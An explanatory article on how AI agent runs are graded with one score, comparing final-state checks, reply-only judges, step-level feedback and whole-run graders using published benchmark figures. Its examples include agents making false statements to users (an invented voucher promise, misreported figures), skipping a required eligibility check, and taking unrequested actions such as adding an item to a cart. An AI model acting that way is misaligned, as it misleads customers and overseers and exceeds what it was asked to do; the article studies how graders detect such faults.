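# Grading a Whole Agent Run with a Single Score

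## What does it mean to grade a whole run with one score?

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a language model, that carries out a task by acting on something outside itself, such as a web browser, a customer database, or a folder of code. The agent receives an observation (a web page, say, or the result of a database query), writes some text to itself about what to do next, and takes an action such as a click or a call to a software tool. The environment returns a new observation, and the loop repeats until the agent stops or runs out of time. One common way to judge how well the agent did the job is to have a person or another language model read the whole record of the run and give it a single score.

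A run is everything an agent observed, wrote and did on one task, from start to finish. Most papers call it a trajectory. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, a collection of web-agent runs with expert verdicts, write it as a sequence:

o₁, (r₁, a₁), o₂, (r₂, a₂), …, oₙ

Each o is an observation, each a is an action, and each r is the reasoning text, or chain of thought, that the agent wrote before that action. The sequence ends with an observation, which is the state the agent left things in.

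The transcript is the recorded part of a run that a grader sees. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the word more broadly, for the complete record of an attempt, including all tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. Graders often get less than that. Lù and colleagues point out that every model grader needs a function that turns the run into text or images it can take in. The result may be anything from a bare list of actions to another model's summary of the observations.

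Developers use these scores to train agents as well as to report results. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent attempts a task and receives a number called a reward, and an algorithm then adjusts the agent to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. In the textbook version, the environment supplies a reward after every action, and the agent tries to maximise the total. An Atari game's score counter can supply these rewards, but a refund desk has no such counter, so the number has to come from a grader.

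### A function from goal and transcript to a number

A whole-run grader takes the goal g and the transcript t and returns one number, G(g, t) = s. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) define a verifier in nearly the same way, as a function from a goal and a trajectory to a score. In the simplest case the score is 0 or 1, though they argue for returning more than that.

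*Choosing Before Acting* (2026) provides a typical recent example with a wider scale. The language model GPT-4o receives the user's request, a reference solution, every tool call the agent made with its arguments and result, and the final response. It then grades the run with a whole number from 0 to 10, where 9 or 10 means that the run completed the task and covered all key requirements, 4 to 6 means real but incomplete progress, and 0 means no effective tool use. The prompt also calls for three yes-or-no judgments about the agent's path: whether it chose reasonable tools, used them in a reasonable order, and used its observations correctly. However, the scoring bands mostly concern completion and omissions, and none specifies how many points to deduct for a bad order, so that is left to GPT-4o.

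### Sight, timing and count

Grades differ in what the grader sees, when the score arrives, and how many numbers the grader gives. These three properties vary independently, though they are easy to confuse, and published work includes most of the combinations.

*Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) changes only when the agent receives feedback and how many numbers it receives. In the paper's mathematical model, every action still earns a reward, but the agent learns only the sum, at the end of the run. The score still depends on every reward, but the agent generally can't recover the individual rewards from it. For example, runs with step rewards 1, 0, 1 and 0, 1, 1 both score 2.

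Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*, used model graders for web and phone agents and distinguished "trajectory-level" from "per-step" evaluation. In trajectory-level evaluation, every step gets zero reward except the last, which gets 1 for success and 0 for failure. But in most of their experiments, the grader received only the instruction, the list of actions and the final screenshot, because earlier screenshots had not improved its accuracy in preliminary tests. "Trajectory-level" here means that the run gets a single score, even when the grader receives only part of the run.

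Conversely, a scoring model can produce many scores even when its training labels record only the end result. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained one of their scoring models to make a prediction after every step of a solution, but the label at each step recorded only whether the final answer was right. Steps can also be scored separately after the agent has finished working. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, by Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), human labellers marked individual steps of mathematical solutions that a model had already completed.

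With the questions apart, the four main kinds of grade line up as follows.

| Kind of grade | What the grader sees | When the score arrives | How many numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-state check | The end result only | After the run | One |
| Reply-only judge | The request and the agent's final message | After the run | One |
| Step-level feedback | Each step, with what came before it | During the run or after it | One per step |
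| Whole-run grade | The goal and the transcript | After the run | One |

A final-state check is a program that grades the result of a run. The standard example comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop or an airline. An agent scores 1 if the final database is identical to the one the correct actions would have produced and the agent's messages contain certain required strings. Otherwise it scores 0. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and to know how much money each of two options would save. The agent passes if the return of that bottle is the only change to the database and the figures "54.04" and "41.64" appear somewhere in its messages, regardless of how the conversation reached that result. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), which adopts the same kind of check, notes that it does not assess efficiency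 or the quality of the interaction.

Some graders fall between the rows. The one in *ParaAgent* (2026) is given the task, the tool results and the final answer, which is more than a reply-only judge gets but less than a full transcript. It gives separate verdicts on the answer's quality, its faithfulness to the tool results and its usefulness, and a fixed rule combines them into a single reward for training. Three passes give a reward of 1.5, a failure on any of them caps it at 0.5, and an answer with claims that the tool results don't support can receive zero.

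### Four refunds

In an invented example, a customer asks a support desk for a 72-dollar refund. The agent must verify the customer, check that the order is eligible, issue the refund and send a reply. The table compares how a careful grader of each kind could grade four runs of this task. The scores out of 10 are only illustrations.

| Run | What happened | Final-state check | Reply-only judge | Step-level feedback | Whole-run grade |
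|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent did all four things | Pass | Pass | Every step right | 10 |
| 2 | The agent skipped the eligibility check but refunded the right sum | Pass | Pass; the reply is the same as in run 1 | Refund step wrong | 5 |
| 3 | The agent did everything right, but the payment service was down, and it told the customer so | Fail | Cannot confirm the outage | Every step right | Depends on the instructions |
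| 4 | The agent acted as in run 1, but its reply also promised a voucher that nobody issued | Pass | Can read the promise, cannot check it | Reply step wrong | 5 |

The final-state check passes runs 1, 2 and 4 because each refunded 72 dollars. Run 4's database matches the target exactly, since the voucher exists only in the message. A check for required strings would also miss the voucher, because it only tests whether those strings are in the reply. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this limit, calling a pass a necessary condition that may not be sufficient. Their example is an agent that issues a return without the explicit confirmation that the shop's policy requires. The check fails run 3, but it would also fail a run in which the agent did nothing, so it can't distinguish the two.

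Runs 1 and 2 give the reply-only judge the same input. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a test bed very close to this example: a simulated support desk, a scripted agent that always follows procedure, and a program that inserts one fault into a correct run and replays it. Four of the six fault types, including a skipped eligibility check, leave the reply unchanged. A 14-billion-parameter model that was given only the request and the reply flagged between 34 and 76 percent of the faults of those four types, but it flagged the original fault-free runs just as often, so it was not detecting the faults at all. When the same model was given every step and told to check each one, it flagged all the faults of those types and none of the 100 clean runs.

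The table shows the best each kind of grade can do, and real graders can do much worse. In Run 4, a grader with the full transcript can compare the promise with the actions and find no voucher. But in Mohammadi's test, the model that checked every step so well still missed most invented promises. The test used four of them, and the model caught one every time but the other three only once in 42 attempts.

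Step-level feedback also has difficulties. A grader can't mark a step the agent skipped, so in run 2 the bad mark has to go on the refund, which came too early. Runs 1 and 3 get identical marks because the agent behaved equally well in both, so the marks alone don't show that the customer in run 3 never got any money.

A whole-run grader has read enough to tell all four runs apart, but its score may not distinguish them. A pass-or-fail grade has only two values, so some of the four runs must share one. A ten-point scale could give each run a different score, but here runs 2 and 4 both get 5, one for a breach of procedure and the other for a false statement to a customer, and the score does not record which. Run 3 deserves a 10, the same as run 1, if the score measures conduct, but belongs near the bottom if it measures whether the customer got what they asked for. Rosset and colleagues avoid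 having to choose by reporting separate scores for process and outcome. An agent that finds the right product but meets a login wall before it can add it to the cart gets full marks for process and zero for outcome.

Teams can also combine several graders by weighting them, requiring all of them to pass, or mixing the two, and the score then depends on which rule they choose. Anthropic's guide sketches a combination for a refund task: a rubric (a written list of criteria) for tone, clarity and grounding in policy, a check that the database shows the refund, a limit of ten turns, and a list of required tool calls. The required calls are identity verification, a refund of at most 100 dollars and a confirmation. Run 2 would satisfy that list, which includes no eligibility check unless the team thinks to add one.

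### Where the terms come from

People graded whole runs before they graded language models. In work from 2012 and 2014, Akrour and others asked people to compare entire trajectories. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) instead showed contractors pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of simulated robots or Atari games and asked which behaviour was better. Short clips gave about a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times the human hours. A model learned to predict the answers, and its predictions served as the reward. The terms "process" and "outcome" became prominent with language models that write out their reasoning. Outcome-based feedback supervises the final result, while process-based feedback supervises each step. Uesato and colleagues compared the two on grade-school arithmetic in 2022 and found similar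 rates of wrong final answers. But among problems with a correct final answer, models that learned directly from answer checks had made a mistake along the way at least 12.4 percent of the time, against 3.8 percent for the best process-based method. Lightman and colleagues extended the comparison to harder mathematics in 2023, using about 800,000 human step labels. In 2024, Pan and colleagues had models grade web and phone agents, and the better graders agreed with benchmark checks or human judges 74 to 93 percent of the time.

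Practice has changed a lot since then. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes a grader that makes tens of tool calls and model calls for each run, about ten times as many as a grader that reads the transcript once. The VeriCUA grader abstains where the recording contains no evidence. Step-level scoring has also spread from mathematics to agents, and it is now less distinct from whole-run scoring. For example, *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards a grader only for predicting the outcome correctly, and uses this to strengthen the step-by-step checking in the grader's written reasoning.

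Neither "outcome supervision" nor "process supervision" fits a whole-run grade, as an experiment by Lightman and colleagues shows. They trained small scoring models on identical sets of solutions with three kinds of label. The first came from checking the final answer. The second came from a large model, which labeled each step up to the first mistake. The third was a single label per solution from the same large model, positive only if it judged every step correct. This third label is effectively a whole-run grade, but the paper classifies it as outcome supervision because each solution gets only one label.

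Each scoring model then picked the best of up to 500 solutions per problem. The model trained on a single label that depended on the steps did better than the one trained on a final-answer check, and the model trained on step labels did best. The first gap arises because an answer check gives full credit to a solution that reaches the right answer by luck, despite bad reasoning. The second comes from the number of labels, since both kinds were based on the same steps and the single label left out only the location of the mistake. This suggests that judging the steps helps even when the judgement is reduced to one number, though the reduction loses useful information. The evidence is limited to choosing among mathematical solutions, where a step is usually either right or wrong. It does not show whether a single score preserves the safety argument for supervising process, which is that an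 agent rewarded for approved steps has less to gain from gaming the result.

### How to tell whether a grader is any good

The usual way to test a grader is to compare its verdicts with those of human experts on the same runs. Suppose an expert and a model grader both judge 100 runs.

| | Expert: succeeded | Expert: failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Grader fails | 5 | 45 | 50 |
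| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The 15 failed runs that the grader passed are false positives. Precision is the share of passed runs that truly succeeded, here 35 of 50, or 70 percent. Recall is the share of truly successful runs that the grader passed, here 35 of 40, or 87.5 percent. Some studies instead count a flagged fault as the positive, and Mohammadi's percentages above are recall in that sense.

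Lù and colleagues put precision first because a common way to train an agent is to collect many runs, keep those the grader passes and train the agent to imitate them. Every false positive is a failed run that the agent learns to copy, while rejecting a good run only wastes some effort. In their 2025 tests, no model grader got above 70 percent precision.

Precision also depends on how hard the tasks are. The same grader passes 87.5 percent of good runs and 25 percent of bad ones. If only 80 of 800 runs succeeded, it passes 70 good runs and 180 bad ones, and its precision falls to 28 percent. Precision measured on a benchmark where agents succeed half the time is therefore a poor guide to precision in a training run on tasks they nearly always fail.

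Plain agreement misleads in a similar way. If 90 of 100 runs failed, a grader that fails everything agrees with the expert 90 times without reading a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, p, with the agreement e that one would expect by chance from how often each grader says pass and fail:

κ = (p − e) / (1 − e)

In the table, the grader and the expert agree on 35 + 45 = 80 runs, so p is 0.80. The grader passes half the runs and the expert passes 40 percent, so chance would give an agreement of 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.50. Kappa is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, which is what the grader that fails everything gets. Rosset and colleagues used kappa to guide the design of their grader, and its kappa rose from near zero to about 0.7 over 32 rounds of changes.

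Kappa does not show which way a grader errs. If the two kinds of mistake in the table were swapped, so that the grader wrongly passed 5 runs and wrongly failed 15, kappa would fall slightly to 0.57, but precision would rise to 83 percent. The grader with the lower kappa may well be better for picking runs to train on.

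## How does a grader get from a long transcript to one verdict?

The simplest way to grade a run is to put the whole transcript into one prompt and ask a model whether the agent succeeded, but long transcripts may not fit. A computer-using agent takes a screenshot at every step, and runs of fifty steps are ordinary, so the images soon fill the model's context window, the amount of input it can take at once. Even when everything fits, the screenshot that shows whether the agent succeeded may be one among dozens. Much of designing a grader is therefore choosing what to leave out, and every choice hides some kind of failure from the grader.

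### One call, with the transcript cut to fit

*WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gave the model GPT-4V the task, the agent's answer and an adjustable number of the latest screenshots, and asked whether the agent had completed the task. Runs had at most 15 steps, and when GPT-4V received every screenshot, its verdicts matched human ones 85.3 percent of the time. Researchers still use this protocol. *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-grained Evaluation* (2026), for example, sent GPT-4o the final 15 screenshots and any final text. The grader never receives the list of actions, and on longer runs it doesn't receive the earlier screenshots either. If an agent picks the wrong departure date on step 3 of 30 and no later page shows the date, the run will look correct to the grader.

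One way to shorten the grader's input is to keep the full list of actions but only the final screenshot, as Pan and colleagues mostly did. Actions are short, so the grader still sees an outline of the whole run. But a click at a given point on the screen is hard to interpret without seeing the page it landed on.

Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, compared several such inputs on 361 desktop tasks. They used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader throughout, and people supplied the reference verdicts. The table shows the percentage of runs on which the grader agreed with the human verdict, for a stronger and a weaker agent. The bottom row is VAGEN, the design Cui and colleagues propose.

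| What the grader receives besides the task | Stronger agent | Weaker agent |
|---|---|---|
| Final screenshot | 73.8 | 79.8 |
| All actions and the final screenshot | 79.8 | 82.2 |
| Screenshots from the last 15 steps | 83.7 | 86.7 |
| Those screenshots and all actions | 84.7 | 85.3 |
| A summary, any screenshot on request, and access to the computer | 92.9 | 93.4 |

Graders generally do better when they see more of the path. The scores in the right-hand column are less impressive than they look, however. About seven in ten of the weaker agent's runs failed, so a grader that failed every run would score about 70.

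### Choosing the screenshots

*An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduced WebJudge, which is meant to keep the important steps in the middle of a run without sending the whole run to the final grader. A model first reads the task and lists its key points, such as the location and minimum rating of a restaurant. It then describes each screenshot and scores its relevance to the task from 1 to 5, and WebJudge removes screenshots that score below a threshold. In a final call, a model receives the task, the key points, the remaining screenshots and the full list of actions, and answers "success" or "failure". On Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites, WebJudge agreed with humans about 85 percent of the time. Rosset and colleagues put the WebVoyager grader at 78.7 percent in the same setting, well below its original figure.

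WebJudge ignores the agent's reasoning text and final reply because some agents don't produce them, and because Xue and colleagues found that invented claims in the reply misled the grader. As a result, WebJudge can't check what the agent told the user. In the refund example, the voucher in run 4 exists only in the reply, so a grader of this kind would miss it. WebJudge is also expensive on long runs, since it makes a call for every screenshot. Its designers trained a small model to take over that stage, so a run of any length needs only two calls to a large model.

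The design has held up with newer models. *StructAgent* (2026) used it with the open model Qwen3.5-27B, and the verdicts matched human labels on 129 of 150 runs, with 7 false positives and 14 successful runs marked as failures. The paper reports its false positives as 4.7 percent, which is a share of all 150 runs. The false-positive rate usually means the share of *failed* runs that the grader passes (15 of 60, or 25 percent, in the earlier worked example). That rate must be higher than 4.7 percent here, because not all 150 runs failed.

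### A rubric written before anyone reads the run

Microsoft's Universal Verifier, built by Rosset and colleagues, has a model write a rubric from the task before it sees anything the agent did. Another call then checks whether the criteria depend on one another. One task was to find the best men's face wash according to either of two magazines and buy it on Amazon. The rubric had three criteria: identify the product, find it on Amazon, and take the purchase up to, but not past, the final commitment. An early version wrote and scored the rubric in a single call, and the model tended to write criteria that the agent had already met.

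The verifier next scores every screenshot against every criterion, which produces a grid called a relevance matrix. In the face-wash run, screenshot 9 scored 10 for identifying the product and 0 for the other two criteria, while screenshot 13 scored 10 for the purchase. The verifier keeps the few highest-scoring screenshots for each criterion. If two tie, it keeps the later one, which is more likely to show the current state. Selecting by criterion prevents several screenshots of one requirement from crowding out the only screenshot of another, which can happen in WebJudge because it ranks screenshots by their relevance to the task as a whole.

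A model then writes down what each selected screenshot shows about its criterion. The verifier uses this evidence to decide which conditional criteria apply and to correct any false assumptions in the rubric.

The verifier scores each run twice, first using only the text record of the agent's actions and then adding the evidence from the screenshots. A model that can see the screenshots tends to fill in support for claims the agent made without any, so a difference between the two scores is a sign that something may have been made up. Where the agent's account and the screenshots conflict, the verifier goes by the screenshots. The face-wash agent lost a point for copying the brand name "Cardon" as "Caron". Another agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a benchmark score by 6.2 percent, although the abstract it had opened gave 2.8. The verifier accepts reasonable inferences.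 For example, an agent may report that online booking is unavailable if no page shows a way to book online.

A separate pass looks for side effects, because a rubric can't list everything an agent might do wrong. One agent, asked only to compare shipping options for a coolant sensor, added the sensor to the cart. Finally, the verifier judges the outcome by whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, and a diagnostic report shows where each failure occurred in the run. A typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria took 65 model calls, 47 of them for the relevance matrix. The system can also repeat its last scoring steps and take the median process score and the majority verdict on the outcome.

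### How the points add up

The process score is a fraction between 0 and 1:

process score = points earned on applicable criteria / points available on applicable criteria

In one of the paper's examples, a user wants to know what a window seat costs on a direct AirAsia flight from Singapore to Langkawi, or to hear that no such flight exists. The rubric allots 2 points for running the search, 7 for finding out whether there are direct flights, and 4 for reporting the seat price, which applies only if there are flights. Direct flights did exist, and the agent earned 2, 7 and 1 points, so it scored 10/13, or 0.77. If there had been no flights, the price criterion would have been left out of both the points earned and the points possible, and an agent that did the rest correctly would have scored 9/9. With the criterion still counted, the same agent would have scored 9/13, or 0.69, because it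 had no price to report. Rosset and colleagues count a process score of 0.8 or more as a pass in their tests, so deciding which criteria apply can decide the verdict.

Invented criteria can also lower a score by enlarging the denominator. One task asked for a live music event in Nashville and for songs by its performers on Spotify. An older rubric also offered three points for ticket information, a link to the event and links to Spotify, which the user had not requested. The agent scored 5/9 and failed. Without those three points in the total, it would have scored 5/6 and passed. The improved system tells the rubric writer to include only what the task requires.

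A rubric can also penalize one mistake several times. In one task, an agent had to find which member of two boy bands had the longest surname and report his net worth. It chose Timberlake, but Kirkpatrick is one letter longer. If every criterion assumes the right name, the agent loses points for the name and again for the net worth. The Universal Verifier instead judges each criterion by the information the agent had at that step, so the agent still earned the points for reporting Timberlake's net worth. This makes the mistake easier to locate, but an agent can earn most of the points and still give the user a wrong answer.

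This is one reason to report process and outcome separately. Another is that an agent can meet obstacles outside its control, such as the login wall described earlier. It loses no process points for these if it reports them clearly, but it does lose points for choosing the wrong product or giving up after one attempt. Of 597 runs by an agent using GPT-5 on Microsoft's WebTailBench tasks, 63.5 percent passed on process and 39.9 percent on outcome, so a developer who published only one of these numbers could make the same agent look much better or much worse.

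### How well the Universal Verifier agrees with people

Rosset and colleagues tested the verifier on two sets of runs by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft agent. In-house experts labelled 140 runs, and annotators hired through the company Browserbase labelled another 106. The table compares outcome verdicts. FPR is the false-positive rate. FNR is the false-negative rate, the share of successful runs that the grader marked as failures.

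| Grader and its model | Kappa, 140 runs | FPR | FNR | Kappa, 106 runs | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.31 |

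The Universal Verifier passes very few failed runs, but it rejects nearly a third of the successful ones. The older graders also became stricter when given the same newer model. On the 140 runs, WebVoyager's false-positive rate fell from 0.45 to 0.10, while its false-negative rate rose from 0.24 to 0.44. WebJudge rejected so many more successful runs that its kappa fell.

Further tests by Rosset and colleagues suggest that the Universal Verifier's advantage depends on both its design and a strong model, although they conclude that it comes from the design rather than the model. Using only GPT-4o, the Universal Verifier reached a kappa of 0.53 on the 140 runs, far above the WebVoyager grader's 0.31 with the same model, but it still passed 36 percent of the failed runs. The false-positive rate was near zero only with stronger models. With a strong model, the design mainly lets the grader be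 strict without rejecting as many good runs.

There are also reasons to discount the headline figures. The designers developed the verifier using the 140 runs, and the experts who labelled those runs followed the same principles that the verifier applies. A bigger problem is that annotators settled the labels for the 106 runs after seeing the verifier's verdicts and reasons. They changed 34 individual outcome judgments, 31 of them from success to failure, in line with the verifier. Many of these changes were probably real corrections, since the verifier had identified mistakes the annotators had missed, but changing labels to match one grader still favours it over other graders. Against the labels annotators gave before seeing its output, the verifier had a kappa of 0.39 and failed 62 percent of the runs they considered successful. The kappa between two annotators working blind was 0.57.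 On this set, the paper's claim that the verifier agrees with humans as well as they agree with each other therefore holds only for the later labels.

The published figures also imply that only about one in six of the 106 runs succeeded. With so few successes, even a false-positive rate of 0.08 means that about four in ten of the runs the verifier passed were failures. Nearly eight in ten of the runs the original WebVoyager grader passed were failures.

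### Graders that go and look

A screenshot can look the same whether or not an agent's change to a file's permissions or a background setting took effect, so VAGEN gives the grader tools to check. A model first condenses each step into what was on the screen and what the agent did, leaving out the agent's plans because they may be mistaken. The grader tries to reach a verdict from this summary and the final screenshot. If it can't, it chooses earlier screenshots to look at. It runs commands or operates the computer itself only if it is still unsure. For example, it might open a shop's order page to check whether the agent bought a book. It returns a verdict with a confidence level of low, medium or high.

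Cui and colleagues justify the design by arguing that checking a task is easier than doing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 55.9 percent of the desktop tasks as an agent and judged 83.1 percent of the runs correctly as a grader, measured against the benchmark's own checking scripts. These figures are not quite comparable, because random guessing would get about half of the verdicts right but complete hardly any of the tasks. The results from removing parts of the system are more informative. Accuracy fell from 83.1 to 78.5 percent without the tools for interacting with the computer, and to 80.5 percent without access to earlier screenshots, so the grader benefits from both the live system and the record. VAGEN also looked at an average of 11.9 images, compared with 14.1 for a grader that took the last 15 steps, because it can stop early.

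A grader with tools mainly needs the environment to still be in the state the agent left it in. Restoring a saved copy of a computer is slow, and repeating the agent's actions may not lead to the same state. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a test of such graders, repeats the actions, so it leaves out tasks with unstable screens and web searches for fast-changing facts such as prices. This makes the test fair, but unstable screens and fast-changing facts are common on live shops and booking sites.

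AJ-Bench contains 516 runs on 155 tasks in web research, files and databases, and office software. It scores graders by F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), scaled to 100. Access to tools raised GPT-5-mini's score from 59.0 to 72.4 and the open model DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. The best grader without tools, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 75.1.

However, much of DeepSeek's improvement came from accepting more good runs, and far less came from rejecting bad ones. On file tasks, tools cut the share of good runs it rejected from 30 to 9 percent, but it passed about half of the failed runs with or without them. On the harder web research tasks, the share of failed runs it passed rose from 21 to 36 percent with tools. GPT-5-mini did better on spreadsheets, where that share fell from 37 to 9 percent. The rise in F1 overstates the benefit for anyone who wants to train an agent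 on the runs a grader passes.

A grader with tools can still misunderstand what they return. In six of the seven task areas, the most common cause of DeepSeek's grading errors was misreading a tool's output. In other cases, it gathered the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One agent had to move all files with duplicate content into a folder, but left one copy of each where it was. The grader compared the files, found seven pairs and noted that a strict reading of the task required moving both copies, but it passed the run because it judged the agent's interpretation "defensible".

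### One reading, many labels

All of these systems end in a verdict on the run, but a grader that reads the whole run at once can also assess individual steps. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides 305 long desktop tasks into 2,814 subgoals, most of which depend on earlier ones. For each step, the grader identifies which subgoal the agent was pursuing and judges whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress toward it, and whether the step completed it. People supplied 67,264 labels for comparison.

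At first, the researchers asked a separate question about each pairing of a step and a subgoal. An average run has 55 steps and about 9 subgoals, so this took roughly 500 questions, before any follow-ups. They then tried one call per step, telling the model which subgoals the agent had pursued in earlier steps, but these calls had to run one after another. The final version uses the simple design from the start of this section, in which a single call receives every screenshot, action and piece of reasoning text and returns all the labels. Such a request can reach 500 megabytes, and of the models they tried, only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family accepted it.

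The quality of the labels varies a lot by question. Measured by the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no" answers, the best grader scored 97.0 on which subgoal a step pursued and 94.3 on completion, close to a second human's 98.4 and 97.6. It scored 74.7 on progress, compared with the human's 94.1, and only 61.9 on feasibility, compared with 91.6. It labeled far fewer subgoals infeasible than people did. This matters for the Universal Verifier's split between process and outcome, which depends on distinguishing obstacles outside the agent's control from those the agent should have overcome.

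To rank agents, Wang and colleagues again reduce the labels to one number, the share of tasks in which the agent completed every feasible subgoal. This number relies mostly on the completion labels, which the grader gets right, and leaves out how the agent completed the subgoals. The step labels show that Claude Opus 5 went 59 steps without progress on one task, but the task counts as a full success because the agent completed every subgoal.

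## Where do whole-run grades and final-state checks disagree?

A final-state check can reject a successful run because the result differs in form from the one the check's author expected. Lù and colleagues give an example from WebArena, a set of tasks on self-hosted websites. The user asks for the closest national park to the largest city in Maine. An agent that names Acadia National Park in a full sentence fails because the check accepts only the bare name.

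A check can also pass a run that reached the right state in a forbidden way. In run 2 of the refund example, the agent refunded the right sum without checking eligibility. A grader that reads the whole run could correct both mistakes, since it can identify a right answer inside a longer sentence and detect a missing step. But it can also miss a fault or penalise something harmless, so a disagreement alone doesn't show which verdict is wrong.

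### What each method costs

Most of the work in a final-state check comes before the first run, when an expert has to decide what the right result looks like for each task and write rules to check for it. Checking a run then costs almost nothing. A model grader can use one prompt for thousands of tasks, but every verdict costs money, though sometimes only a little. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) paid 6.96 dollars for 240 verdicts from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, or about three cents each.

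A more reliable grader takes longer to build. Rosset and colleagues spent three weeks on experiments to build the Universal Verifier, which contains about 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of prompts. Testing such a grader also requires expert labels, which are slow and expensive to collect.

### Good runs that the check rejects

The largest comparison with expert labels is AgentRewardBench, from April 2025. Lù and colleagues collected 1,302 runs by four agents, built on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL. The tasks came from five web benchmarks and ranged from online shopping to updating schedules in business software. Six experts reviewed the screenshots, actions and reasoning text. For each run, they judged whether the agent achieved the goal, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have unintended side effects, and whether it looped through actions without making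 progress. A second expert also labelled one agent's WebArena runs, and the two experts agreed on success 89.3 percent of the time.

On the 1,106 runs in the test set, the benchmarks' own checks had a precision of 83.8 percent and a recall of 55.9 percent. The best of the 12 model graders, GPT-4o given the agent's actions, its reasoning text and a text outline of the final page, had a precision of 69.8 percent and a recall of 83.1 percent. The checks therefore rejected more good runs than the grader did but passed fewer bad ones.

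The checks' performance depended heavily on the kind of task. On WorkArena, a set of basic tasks in business software, they passed 92 percent of the successful runs and none of the failed ones. On WorkArena++, which has longer tasks on the same platform, they passed only 38 percent of the successful runs. On AssistantBench, where agents browse the live web to answer open questions, experts counted only eight successes, and the check passed one of them.

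These errors didn't affect all agents equally. The table shows the percentage of runs that each evaluator counted as successful across the five benchmarks.

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o grader | Benchmarks' checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.0 | 38.0 | 20.4 |
| GPT-4o | 31.3 | 35.3 | 16.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 22.3 | 31.7 | 19.5 |
| Llama 3.3 | 17.0 | 17.5 | 13.3 |

The experts scored GPT-4o nine points above Qwen2.5-VL, but the final-state checks scored it three points below. The grader kept the experts' order but narrowed the gap to under four points, because it overrated Qwen2.5-VL by nine points. On WebArena alone, the grader also got the order wrong, giving Qwen2.5-VL 52.6 percent and GPT-4o 50.0, where the experts gave 33.3 and 42.3. Each agent had only about 78 runs there, so Qwen2.5-VL's lead under the grader amounts to two runs. An evaluator that is wrong by the same amount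 for every agent would still rank them correctly, but the errors of both the grader and the checks varied by agent. The grader overrated Llama 3.3, for example, by hardly anything.

These graders are old, and current models would probably get better scores. Some of the labels may also be wrong. Rosset and colleagues had an expert re-examine 30 runs that the AgentRewardBench annotators had marked as successful, and the expert disputed 8. In one, the user wanted the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, and the agent opened one with a mobile screenshot. If a similar share of all the success labels is wrong, some of the runs that the checks seemed to reject wrongly were real failures, and the checks' true recall is higher than 55.9 percent. The sample included no runs labelled as failures, so we can't tell from it how many successful runs the annotators marked as failures.

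Newer graders can still rank agents differently from the final-state check. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) had four models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, grade old τ-bench runs by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The graders read the shop's or airline's policy and the whole conversation, including tool calls. All four graders' error rates depended on which agent they were grading, even after Li accounted for the task and the outcome. One grader reversed a nine-point gap between the agents because it penalised a procedural habit that the final-state check ignores. The reversal alone doesn't show whether that grader was applying a rule that matters or one it had invented.

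### Side effects and repetition

Side effects matter most for safety, and the graders in AgentRewardBench judged them very badly. Lù and colleagues tested a GPT-4o mini grader with the screenshot, the page outline, both, or neither. Its precision on side effects was between 6.5 and 7.2 percent in all four cases, so about 13 of every 14 runs it flagged were false alarms.

The published recall figures imply that the experts found side effects in 72 of the 1,106 runs, or 6.5 percent. A grader that flagged runs at random would also have a precision of 6.5 percent, so GPT-4o mini's flags carried almost no information. GPT-4o caught 92 percent of the side effects, but only by flagging more than three quarters of all runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best precision, 14.1 percent, but caught fewer than half of the side effects.

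A reviewer who relied on Claude's flags would read seven flagged runs for each real side effect found, and would still miss most side effects. Using the flags as a training penalty would mainly punish harmless runs. The question may be part of the problem, because it asks about unnecessary actions that *could* cause side effects, and almost any stray click on a shopping site could. Final-state checks may also miss side effects. Many of WebArena's checks look for a string in the reply or compare the final web address, so they can't detect that the agent also bought something else.

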